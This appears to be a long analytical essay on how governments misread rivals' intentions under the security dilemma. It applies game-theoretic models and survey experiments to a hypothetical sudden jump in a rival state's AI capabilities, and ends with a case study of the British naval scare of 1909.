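Having offensive weapons is weaker evidence of a state's hostile intent than it seems. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* lists reasons why a state that wanted only security might buy offensive forces. Attack may have a great advantage over defence, or the state may have allies to protect or expect to need to retake territory lost early in a war. It may also think that the threat of a counter-attack deters. Glaser's 1992 article adds that a government might want such weapons to bargain away in arms control talks, or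 buy them because of domestic politics. B could have similar reasons for wanting a model that is good at breaking into computers, so A would have to ask how often a security-seeking state would want one.

### How one misreading can last

A's misreading might do little harm if it were corrected quickly. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) examine when such corrections happen. They define mistrust as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception as imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what it has observed or how far it trusts you. They give the example of US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans thought consistent with existing policy but China regarded as a significant escalation.

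In the simplest version of their spiral model, each of two states chooses a dovish or a hawkish act. A state may be "bad", in which case it always chooses the hawkish act, or "normal", in which case it prefers peace but does not want to be the only dove. For illustration, let peace be worth 1 to a normal state and mutual hostility 0. Acting hawkishly towards a dove is worth 0.6 and acting dovishly towards a hawk is worth −0.8. If µ is the chance that the rival is bad, and a normal rival would be dovish, then

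- a dovish act is worth (1 − µ) − 0.8µ on average
- a hawkish act is worth 0.6(1 − µ) on average

Acting dovishly is at least as good as acting hawkishly if µ is at most one third. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g) / (1 − g + l), where g is the payoff from being hawkish towards a dove and l is the loss from being dovish towards a hawk. The cutoff falls as g or l rises, so peace needs more trust when a surprise attack brings larger gains or is harder to survive.

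At 30 per cent A is just below the cutoff and peace is possible, though not assured, because each side will still be hawkish if it expects the other to be. At 43 per cent A is above the cutoff. Peace also requires each side to trust the other. Even if everyone knew that A was normal, A would act hawkishly if it mistrusted B too much, and B, foreseeing this, would do the same, though both might be normal states that preferred peace.

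Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let one state move first, and the second state mistakes a dovish act for a hawkish one with probability π. If the second state's initial mistrust is 30 per cent and π is one in four, a hawkish-looking act raises that mistrust to 63 per cent. As in the crash-programme calculation, a bad state always looks hawkish and a normal one looks so a quarter of the time. If π is only one in twenty, mistrust rises to 90 per cent. Mistakes are then rarer, but each does more harm because the observer has little reason to suspect one. A government with excellent satellites and a good forecasting record might therefore be more alarmed by an unexplained jump than a government used to being surprised.

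What happens after a misreading depends on whether the misread state knows about it. Suppose states A and B take turns moving first, and B opens with a peaceful move that A sees as hostile. A's mistrust rises to 63 per cent, and A is hawkish on its own turn. If B knows about A's mistake, it understands why A is hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until A sees one correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal states in this position eventually settle into peace.

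If B does not know, it sees only an unprovoked hostile act. A may be bad, A may have misread B's opening, or B may have misread A. Given these possibilities, B's mistrust rises to 49 per cent on the figures above. That is lower than A's but still too high for peace, so B becomes hawkish too. A expected that response whether B was normal or bad, so it learns nothing from it. Both stay hostile permanently, even though both are normal.

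A and B are much closer to this second case. B's leaders know they stole the weights and built no data centres, and they don't know that A is looking for data centres. If A cuts off B's chips, they may conclude that A has found out about the theft, or that A was always going to cut them off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misperception is more common where actions are hard to observe, as with covert and cyber operations.

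They draw a stronger conclusion from a version in which each side remembers only the other's latest move, as successive generations of leaders might, and conflict comes in cycles. After enough time, either side's mistake could have started the conflict, so it is no longer much evidence about the other side's character, and one side tries peace again. They compare this with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 until they agreed to share power in 1957. In this version, conflict persists even when misperceptions become rarer, because each one then does more damage and takes longer to overcome. By contrast, Kydd had concluded from one-shot models that wars between states seeking only security should be a small share of conflicts, especially as information improved.

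The permanent version of the trap probably overstates the danger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each state cares only about its payoff in the current round, so no state makes a risky gesture to improve later relations. Real governments sometimes do, and the restraint in Kydd's model depends on such gestures.

### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

These models assume that conduct reveals something about motives, if imperfectly. Rosato, who argued that great powers always face the security dilemma, thinks conduct reveals far too little to rely on. He summarised his reasons in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

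He argues that plans to use force are private and that even in democracies only a handful of people know them. Outsiders must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a state's goals or form of government. But historians with access to the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even knowing a state's goal would not show whether it plans to use force, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals.

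The other kind of evidence is behaviour. Rosato writes that great powers seldom disarm enough to reveal their intentions, and delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Past conduct is a guide only while the same leaders pursue the same goals in the same circumstances. States also have reasons to mislead, since aggressors want to look peaceful and some peaceful states want to look dangerous. Intentions can also change, so a reading that is correct today may be wrong in ten years.

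His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* tests the argument on relationships that others cite as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that in each case the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

Glaser and Kydd, with Mark Haas and John Owen, challenged Rosato in the journal where he first made the case (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*). Rosato asks whether a government can be confident that its rival is peaceful, and he seems right that it rarely can. In earlier work, Glaser and Kydd each ask whether it can tell a more dangerous rival from a less dangerous one, which requires much less. In the spiral model above, A could live peacefully beside a B that had a 30 per cent chance of being bad.

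Rosato's scepticism also weakens the case for reading a sudden jump as hostile. If a rival's arms cuts reveal almost nothing about its intentions, it is hard to see why its arms gains would reveal much more. A government that accepted his view would keep its estimate at 30 per cent after B's jump. It would still worry, because B can now do more harm and may later want to, but it would have no grounds for calling the jump proof of a hostile plan.

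Rosato's point about security-seekers is harder to answer. The calculation for A and B estimates the chance that B is expansionist, not the chance that B will attack. Even if B is not expansionist, it might strike first out of fear, so A's officials would be wrong to conclude from a low figure that they are safe.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when observers can tell offensive from defensive forces and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. Rosato's pessimism may therefore apply better to AI than to armies, since the same model can serve for both attack and defence. Montgomery's examples include Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies, which are also relevant to what governments have actually treated as evidence of intent.

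### What leaders and intelligence agencies have relied on

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how governments judged an adversary's long-term intentions, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. It covers American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

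She compared three accounts. In the first, observers look at changes in military strength because, in Glaser's words as she quotes them, a build-up can convince an adversary that a state is more dangerous than the adversary had believed. In the second, they look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. In her own account, people notice what their expectations and their jobs have prepared them to notice.

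Soviet forces grew throughout President Carter's term, yet neither he nor his senior advisers cited the build-up to explain their judgments of Soviet aims. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention Soviet military capabilities. Brzezinski came to see Soviet interventions in Africa as part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw them as opportunism.

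Carter's view was closer to Vance's until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter said the invasion changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything before it. It was a costly act, but Yarhi-Milo also stresses that Carter felt personally betrayed, because he had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that June and thought they understood each other. Vance considered the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and still held that view after leaving office.

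Reagan, by contrast, came to trust Gorbachev through four summit meetings. By the spring of 1988, the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for elections and independent courts had persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet intentions had changed. The Pentagon still thought Soviet military power was growing. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, dismissed the same concessions as irrelevant to Soviet aims.

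Such impressions can be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe. He based this on Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and the militarisation of German society.

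Intelligence agencies, by contrast, inferred intentions from arms. American agencies that rated Soviet power higher predicted a more aggressive Soviet policy. The American agencies treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics and did not revise their view of his objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, which helped lead them to exaggerate Soviet hostility. British military planners likewise judged the danger from Germany largely by whether it was ready to fight. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942.

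Yarhi-Milo attributes this to expertise. Agencies can count and track missiles and divisions over many years, so they build up knowledge of them and use it to judge motives, which they have few other ways to judge. A gap in AI benchmark scores is appealing evidence for the same reason. If her pattern holds, A's analysts will be more ready than its cabinet to treat B's jump as evidence of hostile aims, while the cabinet will give more weight to how B's leaders behaved at their last meeting.

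There are limits to how far her findings generalize. All the observers were Western democracies, and she did not try to establish who judged their adversary correctly. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so military planners had less reason to look beyond German arms.

Some of the disagreement Yarhi-Milo found is compatible with sound reasoning. Suppose one of A's ministers starts with a 10 per cent belief that B is expansionist and another starts with 60 per cent. If both consider all three causes of the jump, they end at 16 and 72 per cent, and neither has made an error. But Vance or Weinberger did make an error, under Bayes' theorem, if they gave no weight to acts that one type of state, friendly or hostile, was more likely to take than the other. Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders never revised their beliefs, even in response to costly acts.

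She also noticed a circular argument in the American intelligence estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, and then used the projected forces to infer Soviet intentions. A's analysts would repeat the mistake if they assumed that B was hostile, concluded that it must therefore have hidden data centres, and then counted those data centres as new evidence of hostility. With a likelihood ratio of 4, using the same jump twice would raise their probability that B is hostile from 30 to 87 per cent.

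## Errors that make a jump look deliberate and hostile

On the invented figures, A's officials should raise their belief that B is expansionist only from 30 to 43 per cent, because a jump can have several causes. Real officials have no such figures, and some common errors of judgment would push their estimates higher. Jervis described several of these errors in a 1968 article listing fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another. The eighth is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He had not counted cases, but it seemed to him that leaders had imagined hostile plans more often than they had overlooked real ones.

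Some of this suspicion comes from officials' roles. Parts of any government see distrusting other states as their duty, and officials often feel that assuming hostility is the safe choice when in doubt. Jervis cited an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in pictures than beginners did, although nobody could say which group saw the pictures correctly. He thought career diplomats were similar in that they rarely mistook an aggressor for a peaceful state but often mistook a peaceful state for an aggressor, as British Foreign Office officials did with Germany before the First World War. A's counter-intelligence staff, who spend their careers catching B's spies, would probably be among the first to brief the cabinet on an unexplained jump.

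### Seeing one plan where there are many actors

Governments tend to see a rival as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis argues that this happens because outsiders see only the finished policy, not the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions behind it. They then infer a rational plan that would explain the policy, even though they know that no such plan would explain their own government's policies.

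In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Both grew more suspicious, and each believed the other was mistaking its friendly policy for a hostile one.

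In a variant of the example of A and B, the jump comes from a private company in B. The company distils a foreign model and hires most of the staff of a failed competitor. It announces its results early because it needs investors. Two of B's ministries are arguing over which should regulate it, so neither comments. A's analysts see researchers gathering in one place, official silence, and an announcement a week before a summit, all of which would fit a secret state programme.

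This mistake is easy to make with AI because companies own most of the leading models, but governments compare American and Chinese totals. In their November foreword, for example, the House chairmen attributed Chinese companies' distillation to Beijing.

It can still be right to count a company's model towards its government's strength, because B's government might order the company to hand the model over or B's army might buy access. But the model is much weaker evidence of what B's leaders were trying to do, because the people who decided to train it may have been thinking about customers.

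If A overestimates B's unity, it can also misread B's denials. Suppose B's intelligence service stole the weights and told nobody else. B's foreign ministry would deny the theft in good faith, and A, on finding proof, would take the denial for an official lie. Jervis noted that German diplomats in the Nazi period generally either did not know Hitler's plans or did not sympathize with them, and that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies better.

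### Taking harm for purpose

Jervis wrote that a government injured or threatened by another state's action is apt to believe that the harm or threat was intended. He connected this with leaders' tendency to credit their own influence when a rival does what they want and to blame the rival's motives when it doesn't. A's officials are therefore likely to conclude that B's effort was aimed at A, without considering that A's nine-month lead had prompted it.

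Psychologists call the wider tendency to see intention behind an outcome the intentionality bias. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people's judgments of whether someone had caused a side effect on purpose depended on whether the side effect was good or bad. *The Group Knobe Effect* describes similar experiments about groups. Whether the side effects were good or bad again affected how willing people were to attribute intentions to the group, and people were readier to blame groups for bad side effects than to praise them for good ones.

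If a company in B only wanted customers, A's lost lead is a bad side effect of this sort. If a laboratory in a friendly country had made the same gain, A's officials would probably have been pleased, and few would have asked who planned it.

Deciding in a group does not seem to reduce the intentionality bias. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested groups on this and other biases linked to hawkish choices in three large experiments. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as susceptible as uniform ones.

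The tendency may be stronger in some countries than in others. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) writes that American observers explain ambiguous behaviour by the actor's character, while East Asian observers consider a broader range of influences. The research is mixed, and some studies found similar biases in both groups. Abbe also writes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so considering more influences has not made them more charitable.

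Observers also assume intention when they can't think of another explanation. Jervis cited an experiment with trick playing cards, such as red spades. People needed a long look to identify the first one correctly, but after that they recognised others much faster. He saw a parallel in how analysts read aerial photographs of an enemy's secret weapons-testing sites, which changed once they believed that a previously unknown object might be there. A's officials have never seen a theft of model weights, but after one proven case they would think of theft much sooner.

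### Not seeing oneself as a threat

The spiral model depends on leaders who don't realise that they frighten others. Jervis thought this mistake was hard to correct, because leaders who understand how a rival sees their policy may have to accept an unflattering picture of themselves. In 1907 Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, suggested that to a foreigner reading British newspapers the Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", and that the giant screamed whenever anyone came near. Few other Englishmen could believe that anybody saw them this way.

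Secrecy makes this worse, because many officials don't know what their own side has done. During Eisenhower's presidency, American officials who knew about secret reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union could understand Soviet statements better than colleagues who didn't. Jervis added that the informed officials may sometimes have erred by assuming the Soviet speaker also knew about the flights. If A's spies have been breaking into B's laboratories for years, most of A's cabinet may not know it, and any alarm in B will look unprovoked to them.

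Fear can be enough to make people attack first. *War or Peace?* (2017) describes a game in which two players, who knew only each other's nationality, had 30 seconds in which either could press a red button. If neither did, each American player received $14. If one did, that player received $12 while the other received nothing and could not retaliate. Pressing first is therefore worthwhile, in money terms, if the chance p that the other player will press is high enough that

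12 > 14 × (1 − p)

which is true once p exceeds one in seven. A player needs only a modest suspicion to attack somebody who meant no harm.

The players were 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, with equivalent stakes in each currency. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and students who had earlier described relations between the countries as competitive attacked more often. The researchers then let the attackers switch from the red button to a blue one, which cost both players $2 and ruined neither. Only players who wanted safety rather than harm would switch, and the attacks turned out to be mainly defensive.

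A player attacked with the red button cannot see whether the attacker would have switched, and A's cabinet is in the same position when B's AI capabilities jump. But a game between students for $14 can't show how often real governments act from fear.

### Whether imagining the rival's fear helps

Asking A's officials to put themselves in B's place may not correct these errors. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested perspective-taking in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking among the public in both countries. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. According to *Professor Kai QUEK*, a University of Hong Kong page on Quek's research, the exercise can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under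 threat.

The result depended on what people already believed about the adversary. Someone who thinks B is predatory will imagine predatory plans when they try to see the world as B does.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reuses data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States and finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, though nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* covers 6,292 respondents, some of whom were prompted to consider climate change or nuclear weapons from another country's perspective. The prompt modestly raised support for cooperation with China or India, but only among people with weak party loyalties. Perspective-taking seems to help people who have not yet made up their minds, and A's government may have few such people after a sudden jump.

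People may also sincerely try to understand the other side and still get it wrong. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested this on 839 people in the United States, after a pilot with 297. Half rated nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, as reasons they themselves found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous. The other half rated the same harms as they thought someone worried about the issue would.

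Landau-Wells treated the worried people's answers as a region in a space of possible answers and counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that region. She also generated 500 sets of random answers to see how somebody who made no effort would score.

The guessers beat chance overall, but only because of those who also thought the issue dangerous. The guesses of people who didn't share the worry landed inside the region less often than random answers, although their misses were closer to it than random misses. They had evidently tried, but had the wrong sort of person in mind. Party and ideology did not explain the difference, and thinking about the worried person's emotions first did not make anyone significantly more accurate. If the same is true of governments, officials who are sure that A's lead was harmless will be the worst at working out why B feared it. Officials probably also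 have a harder task, since nobody in this experiment was facing a rival or had any reason to deceive.

Reminding people of reassuring facts has not done much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma. None of these easily lowered people's sense of threat. But the experiments tested only reminders, so they do not show whether two governments would be calmer if offensive and defensive weapons really were easy to tell apart.

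A second experiment in *War or Peace?* did change behaviour, though it involved only 127 American adults. They watched real CNN interviews that presented economic ties between the United States and China either positively or negatively, then played the button game. The positive version reduced attacks on Chinese players, while the negative one made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased attacks. Bell and Quek's repeated surveys in two countries seem the better guide to lasting opinion, but the interview experiment gives reason to worry about the first days after a jump, when commentators are competing to explain it.

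### How strength can add to alarm

Survey experiments suggest that people see a neighbour as more threatening when their own country is stronger. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was six months from its first nuclear bomb and had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using it against them. Some were told that their country was much stronger and that an attack on the neighbour's nuclear sites would work nine times in ten. The rest were told that the two countries were about equal and that an attack would work one time in ten. Although the stated danger was the same, the first group rated the neighbour as more of a threat, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

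An American version in May 2024, with 1,434 people, was closer to A's situation. Satellite images suggested that the neighbour might be building a bomb, and its motives were unclear. Participants leading a much stronger country rated the neighbour's intentions as more aggressive than those leading a much weaker one did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their assessment, and their support for attacking was 1.2 points out of ten higher.

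The last figure is the least surprising, because an attack that will probably succeed is a better option whatever one thinks of the neighbour. Seeing more hostility in the same neighbour is harder to justify, though the effect is small. One explanation is that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy found in four studies that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy.

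A's officials formed their view of B when they were nine months ahead and had little need to study B closely. After the jump, the effect of being ahead should weaken in A and grow in B, whose newly confident leaders may see A as more threatening than they did in January.

### From survey respondents to officials

Most of the people in these experiments were students or ordinary citizens, but the people who judge an AI jump will be ministers and intelligence officers. Kertzer compared political elites with the public in a meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments and found that political scientists overstate the gap between them. Where attitudes did differ, much of the difference came from the make-up of the two groups rather than special expertise.

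Experts misjudge their own public as well as foreign rivals. Kertzer and four co-authors compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

There is less direct evidence on how officials perceive threats. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia was growing stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. That fits the experiments on power, but people who believe their government's claims about its strength may simply also believe its claims about its enemies.

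A survey can't reproduce the conditions in which officials decide. Officials have secret intelligence and weeks to argue, and their careers may depend on the answer. They also decide in groups, and a poll of individuals misses the effects of group discussion. In a large experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. A study of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that conflictual decisions became more likely the more hawks dominated the debate, even after allowing for the president's own leanings.

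An experiment that moves an average answer by a quarter of a point also cannot show how often such errors lead to war. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thought that wars and misperceptions were both too varied to allow a definitive conclusion about that.

### When the rival really is hostile

In April 1940 the British and Norwegian governments knew that German ships were moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as evidence of this. But ships bound for Norway would have taken the same course at first, and the German invasion surprised both governments. Jervis thought their interpretation was too confident, though not foolish, because the evidence also fitted an invasion.

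Past success had also misled the Norwegians, who had stayed out of the First World War and thought they could stay out of the Second. Similarly, a government that has traced three jumps to distillation could wrongly assume that the fourth has the same cause.

The Soviet Union may have been another such rival. Jervis wrote in *Psychology and Security* that a softer American policy might have brought a temporary détente, but he believed Soviet leaders would have kept trying to expand their influence as long as they saw opportunities.

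Leaders who know they are prone to suspicion may therefore have good reason not to correct for it. Jervis's argument is about costs as well as probabilities. If p is the chance that B is hostile, assuming the worst is the better policy when

p × (cost of trusting a hostile B) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless arms race)

If the risk is 30 per cent, precautions are justified when misplaced trust would do more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless arms race. At 43 per cent, 1.3 times is enough. Many cabinets would put the ratio far higher than that. But a cabinet can guard against a 43 per cent risk without persuading itself that the figure is 80, and it will find it easier to relax later if it has kept its precautions separate from its estimate of the risk.

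### Checks an analyst can run

Lectures on bias don't reliably reduce it. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* reports that negotiators who had learned about overconfidence became less overconfident and did much better in simulations. But in another experiment, making people more aware of their habit of explaining behaviour by character strengthened the habit. Changing how analysts work seems more promising, though this is supported mostly by argument.

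The most useful step may be to write down, before any jump, what an innocent one would look like. A's analysts could have written such a description in January.

| What to watch | If a company in B made the jump to win customers | If B's government ran a secret crash programme against A |
|---|---|---|
| Release | On sale soon after training ends | Held back, or released in a weaker version |
| What the model does best | Work that customers pay for, such as programming | Tasks with few buyers, such as attacks on A's power grid |
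| Researchers | Change employers and keep publishing | Stop publishing and move to state bodies |
| No sign of new computing power | Unsurprising if the company copied a model or found a better method | Surprising, so it counts against this explanation |

The columns overlap, because a hostile government can use a good programming tool, and an innocent company may hold back a model that is too good at hacking, as Z.ai did for two weeks in August. But analysts who have written the last row in advance can't decide in April to treat the missing data centres as proof that B hides things well. If they think B could hide them, they have to say so in January and accept that they will learn little from a failed search.

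The most important rows are those that only one explanation fits. Jervis pointed out that as long as Hitler demanded only ethnically German areas, his conduct fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. The takeover of Czechoslovakia fitted only unlimited ambition, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him.

Jervis also suggested making some officials responsible for arguing the other side. He thought critics during the Vietnam War would have been reassured if someone in the American government had been searching both sides' statements for proof that North Vietnam was willing to negotiate. A's government could assign two analysts to build the best case that B's jump was innocent. They should present their evidence all at once, because officials can explain away awkward facts that arrive one at a time.

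Abbe recommends that practitioners seek information about a rival's view instead of imagining it. Landau-Wells's results suggest asking people who share the rival's worry, such as analysts who themselves think A's lead was dangerous. Abbe also favours slowing decisions down and holding a premortem, in which a team supposes its judgment has turned out badly wrong and works out how that could have happened.

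Jervis admitted that his safeguards would take resources from other tasks and increase disagreement inside the government. A cabinet that has just lost eight months of its lead may have little patience with a team whose job is to defend B.

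## Two worked examples: German battleships in 1909 and Claude Mythos in 2026

To tell whether a government imagined a rival's hostile plan, historians need archives from both sides. They have these for the British naval scare of 1909, when the British government concluded that Germany was secretly speeding up its battleship programme. The second case concerns Claude Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and that Chinese officials came to fear. No such archives are available for it, so the evidence comes from public statements and press reports.

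### What the Admiralty learned

German law fixed how many warships the navy would start building each year, so British officials could forecast the German fleet several years ahead. They expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 and Britain to have 18. Dreadnoughts were the big-gun battleships and battle cruisers that had made older ships obsolete. In early 1909 the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, raised the German figure to 17 and thought 21 possible.

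Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, found that many of the reports behind the new figures concerned what German industry could do. Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the shipyards in 1906 and calculated that six of them could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship within two years. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched the Krupp works at Essen, where Dumas saw two huge workshops going up in 1907. By July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, believed Germany could soon start eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty estimated Britain's maximum at six.

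None of this caused a panic, because Germany had a published reason to expand. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, later told the Commons that a 1908 amendment to the German fleet law required a larger output (Hansard, 1909). In the winter of 1907–8 the Admiralty had seen no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of the law's schedule.

In late July 1908 a rumour went round Berlin that the navy would start some of the 1909 ships early. Dumas, then in his last week as attaché, later recalled telling the Admiralty in early August that the Germans wanted to keep their shipyards busy during a trade depression. He wrote this down only after the scare had broken, which would normally make it suspect, but a letter from the time supports it. On 14 August Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, wrote to McKenna about a report that Germany would lay down an extra dreadnought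 because of "slackness of work in German dockyards". The Admiralty therefore had an innocent explanation about five months before it gave the cabinet a sinister one.

In October a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme, and Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed it. The contracts were about six months early, and the German parliament had not yet approved the money. In January Heath reported that the Schichau yard at Danzig was collecting material.

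The Admiralty wanted a second source, so it sent Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and now a senior manager at the arms maker Vickers. In February 1909 he got into the commercial part of the Blohm und Voss yard in Hamburg, from which he could see the rest. He reported that the firm had laid down no extra warships but was gathering material for one. The Schichau yard would not let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a large battleship, about a month before the contract was due.

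| What British officials observed | How they took it | What else could have explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Two contracts about six months early | The ships would be ready early | Idle yards, or a better price |
| A keel already on the slip at Danzig | Accelerated building | The yard wanted to keep its workmen |
| Schichau turned the attaché away | It had something to hide | It had first refused him in August 1908, before the newspapers reported any contract |
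| Krupp bought 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about a year's use by the main British firms together | Armour and guns on a great scale | The 1908 law already called for more ships |

The Admiralty could have considered every explanation in the last column at the time, though it could only have guessed at the better price.

### Where the forecast of 17 came from

In March 1909 McKenna and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, warned of 21 or more. Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the Sea Lords (the admirals on the navy's governing board), had already given the same numbers privately in a January letter to a colleague. He expected 17, or 21 if Germany repeated the early ordering the next year.

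Germany had ten. It did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

The steps from 13 to 17 and from 17 to 21 are each four ships, or one year's programme. To reach 17, Germany had to finish the 1910 ships by the spring of 1912. Slade thought this feasible because he saw no reason why German yards should not complete a battleship in little more than two years. They took 36 to 40 months. If Germany had ordered the 1910 ships six months early, in October 1909, and built them in 36 months, they would have been ready in October 1912, half a year too late to count. Germany did place contracts early, but its yards built too slowly for those contracts to produce the fleet the Admiralty feared.

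Seligmann attributes the mistake to the limits of what the attachés could see. They saw excellent machinery and well-run firms, but had little idea how often the German navy changed its designs or held up inspections, or that the near-monopoly supplier of armour plate almost always delivered late.

### Tirpitz's reasons and the British inference

At the end of March, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German Imperial Navy Office, admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised the two contracts the previous autumn. He said he had done so to get a better price, and that the firms knew they would receive no money before the vote. He expected delivery 36 months after the official date of 1 April 1909. If Schichau had started work early, he said, it had chosen to do so to avoid dismissing workers.

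How far the early contracts should have moved the Admiralty depends on how likely such contracts were if Germany was keeping to its published programme. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance beforehand that Germany was trying to overtake Britain by 1912, and an 80 per cent chance that it was keeping to the programme. Suppose also that a Germany trying to overtake would place contracts early with probability 0.5. These figures are invented, like those for A and B. Officials who could think of no ordinary reason for early contracts might put their probability under the programme at 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the 20 per cent rises to 71. Officials who remembered that the yards were short of work might put it at 0.25, which makes the ratio 2 and the result 33 per cent.

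Fisher had known in August about the shortage of work. By 3 January he was telling the King that the Admiralty knew "secretly and certainly" of Herculean German efforts.

British officials made some of the errors seen in the survey experiments and listed by Jervis. They treated the shipyards and the Navy Office as one actor. Winsloe believed that the German government was lending the firms money to speed up the work, whereas Heath had heard from a German naval officer that private yards would gather material on the mere possibility of an order. Heath also took the closed gates at Danzig as proof of concealment.

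Tirpitz made it worse, because he had always denied ordering ships ahead of the programme. Once the Admiralty learned that this was false, it also stopped believing what he said about completion dates, which was true. Fisher wrote, "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!"

Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, thought that what Germany could do if it needed to mattered more than what it said or intended. This approach is less cautious than it sounds, even though it requires no guess about motives. The Admiralty had more evidence on German shipbuilding than on German aims, yet its worst error was about capability, where its estimate was off by seven ships.

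### How reasonable was the alarm?

Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and several historians have agreed with him to some degree. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on assumption and suspicion. Michael Balfour and Paul Kennedy played down the intelligence because no acceleration took place. Nicholas Lambert argues that the pre-war Admiralty used public fear of Germany to win funding. However, Arthur Marder, whose history of Fisher's navy was long the standard account, largely accepted that the Admiralty's fear was sincere.

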